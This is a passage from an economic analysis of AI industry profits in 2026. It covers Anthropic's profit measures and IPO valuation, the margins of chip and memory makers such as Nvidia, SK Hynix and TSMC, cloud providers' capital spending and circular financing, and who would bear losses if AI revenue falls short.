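The second reason explains high prices better than high profits, because a shortage of compute also raises developers' costs. The same analysis reports that the price of a one-year rental of Nvidia's older H100 processor had risen 40 percent since October 2025. It also argues that Nvidia and TSMC could charge much more than they do, which would shift some of the developers' gains to these suppliers. In its third quarter, for example, Anthropic had plenty of customers, but serving them and developing new models required $5.0 billion of compute at short-term prices.

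SemiAnalysis also made a forecast. Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026), in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B*, predicted in July that Anthropic would make more than $1 billion in the third quarter. Whether they were right depends on what counts as profit:

| Measure of profit, third quarter of 2026 | Result | Over $1 billion? |
|---|---|---|
| Net profit | −$23.3 billion | No |
| Operating profit | −$0.6 billion | No |
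| Operating profit before the donation charge | About $1.4 billion | Yes |
| Adjusted operating profit, also before pay in shares | About $2.5 billion | Yes |

The forecast was wrong about operating profit, but it was a reasonable prediction of how much Anthropic would earn from selling AI, because the donation charge had little to do with those earnings.

The sceptics have a mixed record too. Anthropic had told investors to expect an operating profit of about $559 million in the second quarter. Garicano and Saa-Requejo warned against giving the expected profit much weight because the company also expected to return to losses later in the year. Its operating profit for the quarter was $974 million, and it then returned to losses as expected.

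The accounts support a more modest version of SemiAnalysis's argument. At least one leading developer now earns enough from its customers, or very nearly enough, to pay for its current research and training. A year earlier, none of the published figures came close. But a margin of 8 percent before donations is small for a company whose revenue has grown 12-fold in a year, and it shrank between the second and third quarters.

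### What investors expect

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Two days earlier, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had given an expected price of $70 to $78 a share, but strong demand let the company charge $83. The offering raised $93.5 billion, and Anthropic (2026) reports that business partners including Nvidia, Google and TSMC bought another $26.0 billion of shares at the same price. The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed at just over $97, for a value of about $1.75 trillion (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

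A company's market value depends on what investors expect it to earn in the future, not on what it earns now. Suppose investors want a return of 10 percent a year and expect Anthropic to reinvest all its earnings through the end of 2031. To justify its price at the end of its first day of trading, it would have to be worth about $2.8 trillion by then. If investors expect its profit to grow by 5 percent a year after that, it would have to earn about $140 billion in 2032. If they expect 3 percent growth, it would have to earn almost $200 billion.

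If Anthropic kept a fifth of its revenue as net profit, it would need revenue of $700 billion, about ten times its current annual rate, to earn $140 billion. PitchBook calculated that to justify its May valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent. It estimated that the company would be worth 70 to 81 percent less if the margin fell below 35 percent. So the share price depends heavily on whether competition pushes down the price of AI.

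Some of Anthropic's value is cash, since selling shares brought in about $118 billion. The rest is an average over very different possible futures. Investors who didn't mind risk would pay the same price for a guaranteed profit of $140 billion a year as for a 25% chance of $560 billion a year and a 75% chance of nothing. Investors may also expect Anthropic to succeed at other developers' expense, in which case its shares could be worth the price even if AI developers as a group never earn much.

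## Why do chip and memory makers earn so much?

In the third quarter of 2026, the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix made an operating profit of $62.8 billion, while Anthropic made an operating loss. Customers pay developers for AI models, but so far the largest profits have gone to the companies that make the hardware. This is because AI models are easier to copy than the machines they run on, and because hardware is in short supply.

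### Who profits from an invention?

In *Profiting from Technological Innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why inventors often earn less than the companies that imitate them. He argued that who profits depends mainly on how easily rivals can copy the invention and who controls the complementary assets. Copying is harder when patents protect the invention or when the important knowledge isn't visible in the product. Complementary assets are whatever else it takes to make and sell the invention, such as factories, distribution or repair services.

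Teece also gives the example of EMI's CT scanner, stressing that hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine. EMI had little experience of providing either, while American rivals such as General Electric already provided both. Once those rivals could build scanners too, EMI's invention was no longer enough to keep it ahead.

Owners of complementary assets earn large profits only if those assets are scarce. An AI developer needs both offices and processors, but many landlords can supply offices.

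| | Complementary assets are plentiful | Complementary assets are scarce |
|---|---|---|
| **Invention is easy to copy** | Users gain most, because competition lowers the price | Owners of the scarce assets gain most |
| **Invention is hard to copy** | The inventor gains most | The inventor and the owners bargain over the gains |

AI models are somewhere between the two cells on the right. Rivals soon match a new model, but customers still pay extra for the best one, and the compute to run it is scarce. Hardware makers are in a stronger position because their scarce assets are also inventions, some of which rivals have failed to copy for decades.

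Teece advised inventors to secure scarce assets before imitators arrive, by owning them or signing contracts for them. Google did this early by designing its own AI processors. Anthropic signed many of its compute contracts later, when compute was already scarce and expensive.

### What a shortage does to prices

Suppose four cloud companies each want one batch of memory chips, which costs $10 to make. After all other data center expenses, a batch would be worth $50, $40, $30 and $20 to the four companies. If competing manufacturers can supply four batches, the price falls to about $10, and the buyers together gain about $100.

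Now suppose the manufacturers can make only two batches. The price has to be above $30 so that the third buyer drops out, but no higher than $40 so that the second doesn't. At $35, the manufacturers make a $50 profit on two batches, compared with almost nothing on four. The two remaining buyers gain $20 between them. The shortage has made the manufacturers $50 richer, the buyers $80 poorer and everyone together $30 poorer.

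Economists call a scarce, essential input a bottleneck. A data center's processors are useless without memory, so when memory is scarce, a buyer will pay almost any price for it as long as the whole project is still worthwhile. If two essential inputs are scarce, their suppliers compete for the same money, because the buyer cares only about the total price of a working system.

Nvidia and the memory makers seem to be in this position now. The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026) reports that Nvidia's adjusted gross margin rose to 74.9 percent in the quarter to October despite soaring memory prices. But Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71 to 72 percent in the next quarter, on revenue of about $130 billion. Its direct costs would therefore grow by about 27 percent while its revenue grows by 12 percent. More expensive memory is probably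 part of the reason, although starting production of a new generation of processors also raises costs. Nvidia's gross profit would still grow, from about $87 billion to $93 billion.

### The suppliers' results

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net profit of $65.3 billion. SK Hynix kept 80 percent of its revenue as operating profit (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026). Samsung's chip division earned 106.5 trillion won on revenue of 147.1 trillion won (Xinhua, *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand*, 2026). TSMC's margins are from *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026), and the figures for Micron and ASML are from their own earlier results.

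| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $77.5 billion | 67% |
| Samsung's chip division | Third quarter of 2026 | About $110 billion | About $80 billion | 72% |
| SK Hynix | Third quarter of 2026 | About $79 billion | $62.8 billion | 80% |
| TSMC | Third quarter of 2026 | $46.7 billion | About $27 billion | 59% |
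| Micron | Quarter to November 2025 | $13.6 billion | $6.1 billion | 45% |
| ASML | All of 2025 | €32.7 billion | About €11 billion | About 35% |

The first four earned almost $250 billion in one quarter, more than 14 times Anthropic's revenue. SK Hynix's margin was only about 47 percent a year ago, so Micron's has probably risen a great deal since 2025.

SK Hynix's profit is mostly a result of higher prices. In *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*, an account of the company's earnings call, 董 (2026) reports that it sold only about 10 percent more DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones, than in the previous quarter, while the average price rose by more than 25 percent. Net profit, at 39.8 trillion won, was much lower than operating profit, mainly because of currency losses and a fall in the value of the company's investments.

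### What keeps rivals out

Nvidia's main protection from competitors is its software. Since 2007 programmers have used its CUDA platform to write code for its processors, and much of the software for training AI models depends on it. A customer who switches to another company's processors may have to rewrite and retest years of code. Nvidia also sells the networking equipment that lets dozens of processors work as one machine, so a rival needs good software and networking as well as a fast chip.

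TSMC's advantage is its manufacturing skill, which shows in its yield, the share of chips that work. Suppose a silicon wafer costs $20,000 to process and holds 60 large chips. If 80 percent of the chips work, each good one costs $417. If a less experienced manufacturer gets only 50 percent to work, each good one costs $667. That manufacturer would have to cut its price per wafer by more than a third to match TSMC's price per working chip, and it can improve its yield only by making many more chips.

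Yield matters even more for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because one bad layer can ruin a stack. If each step in stacking 12 chips succeeds 99 percent of the time, 89 percent of the stacks work. At 95 percent, only 54 percent do. Processor designers also test each manufacturer's memory at length before buying it, so a new supplier can't respond quickly to high prices.

ASML has no competitor for its most advanced machines. They fire a laser at droplets of molten tin to produce extreme ultraviolet light, then focus the light with some of the smoothest mirrors ever made. Yet ASML has the lowest margin in the table, partly because the machines are expensive to build and partly because it has only a handful of large customers and has to bargain with them. Three of those customers, TSMC, Samsung and Intel, helped pay for the technology's development in 2012.

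### Why doesn't TSMC charge more?

TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced AI processors, so it could probably charge much more. In July its chairman, C.C. Wei, said he envied memory makers' 86 percent gross margin but joked that 68 percent would be enough for TSMC, according to 钛媒体's *台积电：不会因市场供应吃紧就突然大幅调价*. TSMC's margin last quarter was 66.4 percent. If its costs stayed the same, it would have to charge 2.4 times as much to reach 86 percent.

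Wei ruled out sudden four- or fivefold price increases, saying customers couldn't survive them. He may mean it, but restraint also serves TSMC's interests. Designing a chip for a second manufacturer is expensive, so customers will do it only if TSMC's prices rise enough to justify it. At last quarter's rate, TSMC makes an operating profit of about $110 billion a year. If it raised prices and gained an extra $100 billion once, but permanently lost a fifth of its annual profit as customers left, it would be worse off within five years.

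Memory makers have less to lose by taking all the profit they can during a shortage. Ordinary memory chips from different manufacturers are close substitutes, so buyers choose the cheapest whenever supply is sufficient. A memory maker that gave up profit during a shortage couldn't count on its customers' loyalty later.

TSMC is raising its prices gradually. CNA's *日經亞洲：台積電2027漲晶片價格 基本漲幅5%至10%* (2026) relays a report that it plans increases of 5 to 10 percent in 2027 to cover the rising cost of materials, equipment and overseas factories. Its third-quarter gross margin was lower than the previous quarter's, a fall that Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes to growing shipments from its newest manufacturing process.

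TSMC's restraint on pricing probably does little for people who use AI. While processors are scarce, Nvidia can charge as much as its customers will pay, whether having a chip made costs it $1,000 or $2,000. Higher TSMC prices would mostly move profit from Nvidia to TSMC.

### How much of the memory profit comes from AI?

Samsung and SK Hynix also sell memory for phones, laptops and ordinary servers. Samsung's memory revenue was 140.7 trillion won in the third quarter (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 분기 영업익 100조 돌파…메모리 매출만 140.7조*), and memory prices rose for every use, led by servers. So not all of the profit came from AI companies.

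AI is still responsible for much of the rest, because a factory that makes HBM has less capacity for ordinary memory. Buyers of phones and laptops then pay more too. Samsung both gains and loses from higher memory prices. Its division that makes phones, televisions and appliances had an operating loss of 0.8 trillion won, while its chip division earned record profits.

Ordinary DRAM may now be more profitable than HBM. SK Hynix has agreed on higher HBM prices for 2027 and expects them to narrow the profitability gap between the two considerably, which suggests that HBM is currently less profitable. This can happen because HBM makers often agree on prices well before delivery, while ordinary DRAM prices can jump during a shortage.

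### Following $100 down the supply chain

In the second quarter of 2026, its most profitable quarter, Anthropic spent about $48 of every $100 in revenue on compute and kept about $8 as operating profit. The remaining $44 or so went to employees, marketing and other expenses.

Cloud companies don't publish what they spend on each customer, so any breakdown of the $48 is partly guesswork. We assume that half pays for Nvidia's hardware, a quarter is the cloud company's operating profit, and the remaining quarter pays for electricity, buildings, staff and other equipment.

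Nvidia then receives $24. Its gross margin is 74.8 percent, so it spends about $6 making what it sells. Assume that $3 of that $6 goes to memory makers, $1.80 to TSMC and the rest to other suppliers, and that ASML eventually receives 12 cents for machines.

| Company | Receives | Operating profit | Reported | Assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developer | $100.00 | $8 | Compute costs and margin | That Anthropic is typical |
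| Cloud company | $48.00 | $12 | Amount received | Margin of 25% |
| Nvidia | $24.00 | $16 | Margin of 67% | Half of cloud spending |
| Memory makers | $3.00 | $2.40 | SK Hynix's margin of 80% | Amount received, same margin on HBM |
| TSMC | $1.80 | $1.06 | Margin of 59% | Amount received |
| ASML | $0.12 | $0.04 | Margin of about 35% in 2025 | Amount received |

In this example, Nvidia makes about twice as much profit as the developer. It would still make more than the developer if as little as 26 percent of the cloud spending went on its hardware. At Anthropic's third-quarter margin, the developer would have lost about $3.

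The example also shows why Nvidia has to worry about memory prices. If the memory makers doubled their price and Nvidia absorbed the increase, their profit would rise from $2.40 to $5.40. Nvidia's profit would fall from $16 to $13, and its gross margin would fall to about 62 percent.

Anthropic probably sends Nvidia less than this, because it also rents processors designed by Google and Amazon. More importantly, the example spreads the cost of hardware over the years customers use it, while cloud companies pay for it upfront. Nvidia's data center revenue last quarter was $107.6 billion, more than six times Anthropic's total revenue. Most of today's chip profits therefore depend on what cloud companies expect to earn from AI. If they lowered their expectations, Nvidia's sales could fall even while spending on AI models kept growing.

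### Are Nvidia's profits reliable?

Nvidia also invests in companies that buy its products, a practice critics call circular. By late October 2026 it held investments worth $109.7 billion, according to Open Magazine's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles To $115.8 Billion In Q3* (2026), though not all of these are in customers. Suppose Nvidia buys $10 billion of shares in a developer, which spends the money on processors that cost Nvidia $2.5 billion to supply. Nvidia reports a gross profit of $7.5 billion and owns shares worth $10 billion. If the developer fails and the shares become worthless, Nvidia has lost $2.5 billion overall.

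The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, is investigating Nvidia's accounting. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* reports that the inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges. Its focus is unclear. American media have also raised questions about Nvidia's decision last year to report sales by the location of customers' headquarters instead of by billing address, which removed Singapore from its breakdown. That change does not affect Nvidia's total reported sales.

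Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, had resigned as chief executive earlier in November in a separate scandal. Tangermann (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"*, reported that the shares had lost 40 percent of their value in a month. No regulator has publicly found Nvidia's profits to be wrong. Its suppliers TSMC and SK Hynix are also earning record profits, which makes it hard to believe that demand for Nvidia's products is imaginary.

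### Why these profits might shrink

High margins give customers a reason to find alternatives. Suppose Nvidia sells a processor for $30,000 that costs $7,500 to make, and Amazon designs one that costs $9,000 to make and does 60 percent as much work. Amazon then pays $15,000 for the work of one Nvidia processor, half of what Nvidia charges. If design and software cost $3 billion, Amazon recovers that money after replacing 200,000 Nvidia processors, ignoring the extra electricity and space that weaker chips need. Only a few companies buy processors on that scale, and they are Nvidia's largest customers.

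Google has designed its own AI processors for more than a decade, and Amazon designs its own, called Trainium. AMD sells processors to anyone, as Nvidia does, but it has had to offer more than a lower price. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, if OpenAI bought enough processors and AMD's share price met certain targets. AMD's willingness to offer that much stock to win one customer suggests how valuable Nvidia's position is.

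Rivals such as Google, Amazon and AMD threaten Nvidia much more than they threaten its suppliers, because they also need HBM and advanced manufacturing, mostly from TSMC. While those are scarce, an extra Google processor may use capacity that would otherwise have gone to Nvidia, so total supply hardly grows and prices can stay high. Nvidia's margin is most at risk when the shortage ends, because customers will then have both alternatives to Nvidia and enough chips to choose from.

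Memory makers face a different danger, which is building too much. Suppose three companies each make 30 units of memory at a cost of $10 a unit. Customers want 100 units and will pay up to $40 for each, so each company makes a $900 profit. Any one of them could build a factory for another 10 units and sell them all at $40. But if all three do it, they make 120 units, and competition pushes the price down to $10, wiping out their profits. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the companies don't learn the outcome until the factories open years later.

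Memory booms have repeatedly ended in gluts and heavy losses. In 2023, after a boom during the pandemic, SK Hynix had an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won and Samsung's chip division lost almost 15 trillion won. Micron lost $5.8 billion after tax in its 2023 financial year. Earlier gluts bankrupted Germany's Qimonda and Japan's Elpida, which is one reason only three large manufacturers remain. Some of today's profit therefore compensates investors for surviving the bad years, but it is far more than they needed to make up for at least the last downturn. SK Hynix earned over ten times as much in one quarter of 2026 as it lost in all of 2023.

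### Will the shortage last until 2030?

SK Hynix expects memory to remain scarce through 2030. Its managers argue that new factories take years to build and that each generation of chips is harder to make. HBM also uses more manufacturing capacity than ordinary memory, so supply doesn't grow in proportion to new factories. The managers say SK Hynix has effectively sold all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, counting both long-term contracts and orders still under negotiation. Samsung also expects the shortage to get worse in 2027. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, accepts that the familiar boom-and-bust cycle is giving way to a contract-based business, but only "for now".

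The forecast is plausible if spending on AI keeps growing as SK Hynix expects. The company cites a prediction that the market for AI data center infrastructure will grow by about 40 percent a year until 2030, making it almost four times as large as in 2026. It expects the industry to supply about 25 percent more DRAM in 2027. If supply kept growing at that rate, it would be only about 2.4 times as large by 2030. But if the AI infrastructure market grew by 15 percent a year, it would be only 1.7 times as large by then, and memory makers could easily build too much capacity.

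Customers are also learning to use less memory per processor. According to 董, some large buyers, reportedly including Nvidia, are switching from 12-layer HBM stacks to eight-layer ones so that they can build more processors from a limited supply. SK Hynix responds that these buyers will then need more stacks, and that its forecast for HBM demand hasn't changed.

The size of the shortage is also uncertain, because buyers who fear a shortage often order more than they need or place the same order with several suppliers. SK Hynix's managers said customers wanted more than twice as much HBM as the company could supply. If real demand is twice supply and stops growing today, output growing by 25 percent a year would catch up in about three years. If real demand is only 30 percent above supply, output would catch up in little more than a year.

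## What do cloud companies gain, and who loses if revenue falls short?

In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), made an operating profit of $17.8 billion, slightly more than Anthropic's revenue. But over the year to September, Amazon as a whole spent $42.4 billion more than its operations brought in, mainly because it was building data centers. Cloud companies already earn a lot from AI, but whether they earn more than they spend depends on revenue they expect over the next several years.

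### Four ways to gain

Most of the money comes from renting out compute. Amazon's figures below are from Amazon (2026) and an account of its earnings call by 华尔街见闻, a Chinese financial news site. Microsoft's are from Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), and Google's are from Gerut's *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026) and Rijo's *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). A backlog is the value of services customers have signed contracts for but haven't yet received.

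| Third quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Growth in a year | Operating margin | Backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (AWS) | $46.0 billion | 39% | 39% | $578 billion |
| Microsoft (Azure) | $33.2 billion | 48% | Not published separately | $677 billion, including other business products |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% | 36% | $568 billion |

These margins have risen as the businesses have grown. A year earlier, AWS's margin was about 35 percent and Google Cloud's about 24 percent.

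Cloud companies also resell models. Amazon's Bedrock service offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and others, and the 500 largest American companies spent nearly seven times as much on it as a year earlier. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy expects six to eight comparable frontier models within two or three years, with most companies using several. Amazon could then earn money whichever model a customer chose, while the developers would have to compete on price. Joshi (2026) argues in *AI is becoming a financial engineering business* that as models become interchangeable, the advantage will move to companies that can finance and run data centers most cheaply.

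Cloud companies can make large gains on their shares in AI developers, but the amounts vary widely. Amazon recorded a $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release shows that its investment in OpenAI reduced its net profit by $3.1 billion in the same quarter and added $0.2 billion a year later. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $8.7 billion on its shareholdings in the third quarter of 2026, though an analyst quoted by Gerut attributes the loss to Alphabet's stake in SpaceX. Most of these gains and losses are on paper, and the companies receive no cash unless they sell their shares.

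The benefit to cloud companies' own products is harder to measure. According to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), Google's chief executive said AI had helped the number of searches grow at its fastest rate in five years. But search revenue grew only 12 percent, down from 19 percent in the first quarter. AI answers may lead people to search more often but click on fewer ads per search.

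Microsoft sells an AI assistant called Copilot with its office software, and it had 30 million paid seats by July, according to *Microsoft Profit Jumps 31% to $35.8 Billion as AI, Cloud Drive Growth* (Open Magazine, 2026). If each seat brought in $20 a month, that would be $1.8 billion a quarter. Microsoft also charges some customers by how much they use Copilot, and *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of such customers grew by more than 75 percent in a quarter. Copilot probably still brings Microsoft much less revenue than OpenAI does. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI generated $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the third quarter.

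### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic?

AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) adds up the signed contracts for AI compute that it could find. OpenAI's are worth $730 billion and Anthropic's $672 billion. Comparing these contracts with the suppliers' backlogs gives a rough idea of how much each supplier depends on the two developers:

| Supplier | Backlog | Contracts with the developers | Share of backlog |
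|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | $664 billion | About $300 billion (OpenAI) | 45% |
| Amazon | $578 billion | $248 billion (both) | 43% |
| Microsoft | $677 billion | $250 billion (OpenAI only) | 37% |

The figure for Oracle's backlog comes from Moadel's *Oracle Surges 7% as AI Cloud Backlog Hits $664B* (2026). The true shares may be lower, because AIStockWire counts contracts at their full original value, including optional amounts, while backlogs exclude what suppliers have already delivered. But the shares are high enough that losing one developer would hurt any of the three suppliers. About 70 percent of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI, according to an estimate in Corden's *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (2026).

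A contract also protects a supplier only if the customer can pay. Anthropic can't cancel most of its contracts, but if it ran out of money, its suppliers would have to try to recover what it owed them alongside its other creditors.

### Spending now, counting the cost later

Joshi reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest $745 billion in 2026. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, up from $128 billion in 2025 (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Alphabet plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027.

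Companies can report record profits while spending this much because depreciation spreads the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it. Suppose a company buys equipment for $50 billion in the first year, $100 billion in the second and $200 billion in the third, and spreads each purchase over five years. In the third year it pays $200 billion, but depreciation reduces its profit by only $70 billion. If it then stops buying equipment, it saves cash immediately, but depreciation stays at $70 billion for another two years.

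Profit also depends on how long the company expects the equipment to last. If it spread the same purchases over three years, depreciation in the third year would be about $117 billion. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of progress in AI.

Capital spending immediately reduces a company's free cash flow, which is the cash from its operations minus that spending. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter. The company had already raised $84.8 billion in June by selling new shares. The Next Web reported in October that Meta's free cash flow had also turned negative.

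The same article cites Bloomberg's count of more than $3 trillion in spending commitments by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. These include leases lasting up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Rijo reports that Alphabet alone has $924 billion of purchase commitments to suppliers, well above its $568 billion backlog of customer commitments. Its advertising business can pay for part of the difference.

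### Circular financing

Nvidia isn't the only supplier that invests in its own customers. The best-known case of circular financing involves Microsoft and OpenAI:

1. From 2019, Microsoft promised OpenAI about $13 billion, part of it as credit for using Azure.
2. OpenAI used Azure to train and serve its models. In 2025 it paid Microsoft about $16 billion.
3. Microsoft counted the payments as revenue and bought more processors for its data centers.
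4. In October 2025, OpenAI changed its corporate structure. Microsoft came out with about 27 percent of the company, and OpenAI promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.
5. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI generated $10 billion of revenue for Microsoft.

Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in 2025 and that one quarter of 2026 was about twice what Microsoft had promised to invest, so at least half of the money must have come from elsewhere. Some of it comes from OpenAI's customers. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's revenue was approaching $50 billion a year at the end of September, or less than $12.5 billion a quarter. Microsoft's $10 billion would take at least 80 percent of that, and OpenAI also has to pay its employees and other suppliers. So it still needs investors, and some investors in AI companies are also their suppliers,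 like those that bought Anthropic's shares in November.

A supplier can also sell to a company it partly owns. Rijo reports that Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google has a minority stake. The contract makes up only 3 percent of the backlog.

Much of this is ordinary vendor finance. A tractor maker may lend a farmer the money for a tractor, and the farmer repays the loan from the harvest. The loan misleads nobody if the farmer needs the tractor and can afford it. Vendor finance inflates demand when it leads customers to buy more, buy sooner or pay a higher price than they otherwise would.

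During the telecom boom of the late 1990s, the equipment maker Lucent agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, a young telephone and internet company, largely to buy Lucent's products. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001. An American appeals court later upheld a finding that Lucent had made Winstar buy equipment it did not yet need, which helped Lucent meet its revenue targets.

One way to tell the difference is to check whether customers are using what they buy. Jassy told investors that customers were "gobbling up" Amazon's AI capacity almost as fast as the company could install it, so there is little sign of equipment sitting idle as it did at Winstar. But heavy use doesn't prove that a customer can pay for the processors in the long run, because a developer might be using them to answer questions from people who pay nothing.

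### Are investors paying for the profits?

In August 2026 the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo compared profit margins across four parts of the AI industry: energy, chips, cloud computing, and models and applications. Apollo (2026) reports that margins are higher the further a company is from the end user, at 41 percent upstream and minus 59 percent for companies that sell models. It concludes that investors, not customers, are paying for the boom's profits, because suppliers can keep earning their margins only while somebody finances the model developers' losses.

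The minus 59 percent figure is weak because it is an unweighted average of estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic from different quarters. Anthropic's operating margin in its quarter turned out to be 8 percent, so the average implies about minus 126 percent for OpenAI. If OpenAI had half of Anthropic's revenue, the revenue-weighted average would be about minus 37 percent. The figures for the other groups have a different problem, since those groups include companies such as Foxconn and NextEra Energy that do most of their business outside AI.

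Apollo's conclusion also doesn't account for how cloud companies pay for equipment. Amazon's operations brought in $168.3 billion in the year to September, enough to cover 80 percent of its capital spending. Much of that money came from customers who weren't necessarily paying for AI, including shoppers, advertisers and users of ordinary cloud services. Amazon's shareholders are still taking a risk, because the company could have paid them the money instead.

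Apollo is right that AI users don't yet pay for everything suppliers sell, but it's too simple to say that investors cover the rest. That description fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, whose revenue covered about 97 percent of its operating costs in the third quarter.

Apollo also has a financial interest in the subject. According to Joshi, it is part of a $200 billion arrangement, organized by Google, to finance chips and data centers for Anthropic. It is also working with Nvidia and other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. A firm that finances AI benefits if companies think they need more outside capital, but it has little reason to scare off other investors. It is therefore hard to say which way this interest would bias the comparison.

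### How much revenue would cover a year's investment?

Suppose the $745 billion invested in 2026 buys equipment that lasts five years, investors want a return of 10 percent a year, and electricity, staff and other running costs take a quarter of revenue. Repaying the investment with that return takes about $197 billion a year for five years. Because running costs leave only three-quarters of revenue for this, the equipment has to bring in about $262 billion a year.

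| Average life of the equipment | Revenue needed each year |
|---|---|
| 3 years | $399 billion |
| 5 years | $262 billion |
| 8 years | $186 billion |

This is only for one year's investment. If the four companies invested $745 billion every year and the equipment lasted five years, they would eventually need about $1.3 trillion in revenue a year.

At third-quarter rates, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud together bring in $157 billion more a year than they did a year earlier. That is well short of $262 billion, but the comparison is a little unfair because most of the new revenue came from equipment bought when spending was lower, and some of the investment improves Google's search engine or Meta's advertising instead of producing cloud revenue.

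On the same assumptions, Amazon needs to bring in $45 billion a year from the $128 billion it invested in 2025, and AWS's annual revenue has since grown by $52 billion. Amazon needs another $77 billion a year from the $220 billion for 2026. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40 percent in 2027, which would add at least $74 billion to its current annual revenue rate. If Jassy is right, Amazon's investment will roughly pay for itself, although some of the new revenue has to replace what aging equipment used to earn.

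But cloud revenue that comes from developers' borrowed money may not last. Suppose half of the new equipment serves AI developers, and they spend 48 percent of their revenue on compute, as Anthropic did in the second quarter. They would need about $273 billion a year from their own customers to pay for their half. Anthropic and OpenAI together bring in less than $120 billion a year, and they need much of that to pay for older equipment. Anthropic's revenue has grown 12-fold in a year, so $273 billion is possible, but only if the whole industry keeps growing very quickly.

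### Who would bear the losses?

If revenue falls short, shareholders lose money before lenders do. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion, of which shareholders provide $4 billion and lenders $6 billion. If it turns out to be worth $7 billion, the shareholders lose $3 billion and the lenders lose nothing. If it is worth $5 billion, the shareholders lose their entire $4 billion and the lenders lose $1 billion.

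Share prices can fall well before a customer misses a payment. In October, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was almost $50 billion a year, while investors had been circulating a figure of about $70 billion. Most of the gap arose because investors had added sales through cloud partners, which Anthropic's revenue figure also includes. On the day of the report, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI compute, fell 8 percent, Oracle's 6 percent and Nvidia's 3 percent. Cape Fear Advisors cautions that the timing doesn't prove the report caused the falls.

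Lenders to Amazon or Microsoft are fairly safe because those companies have other profitable businesses, but a company that depends on one AI developer is a riskier borrower. Cape Fear Advisors found that AI developers' commitments to the data center company Nscale were worth 3,133 times its annual revenue. If those commitments fell through, Nscale would have little other income to repay its debts.

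Guarantees can shift losses to the guarantor. Alphabet has guaranteed $98.5 billion of obligations for other companies' data centers and power equipment. If a developer can't pay the rent on a data center, Alphabet may have to pay it, even if Alphabet doesn't own the data center.

Chip and memory makers would lose future orders. They have already been paid for the equipment they delivered, but they could be left with new factories and too few customers. Their workers would suffer too, as would countries that rely on chip exports, such as South Korea and Taiwan.

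In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one part of the financial system was increasingly likely to spread to another. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank's estimate that large technology companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds this year, about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Pension funds and insurers buy many such bonds, so people who have never invested directly in AI could lose money.

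The Bank also estimated these companies' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, including existing debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). This is not a forecast of losses, because most of the commitments pay for things the companies can use, and a guarantee costs nothing unless somebody defaults. The Bank found the British financial system resilient so far, but noted that AI investment had supported global growth, so a sudden fall in spending could hurt the economy even if nobody defaulted.

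### What earlier booms left behind

Investors can lose heavily on a technology that turns out to be very useful. In the British railway boom of the 1840s, companies raised far more money than their lines could repay. Railway shares lost about two-thirds of their value between 1845 and 1850. But the network grew from roughly 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,000 in 1850, and passengers and manufacturers kept using it.

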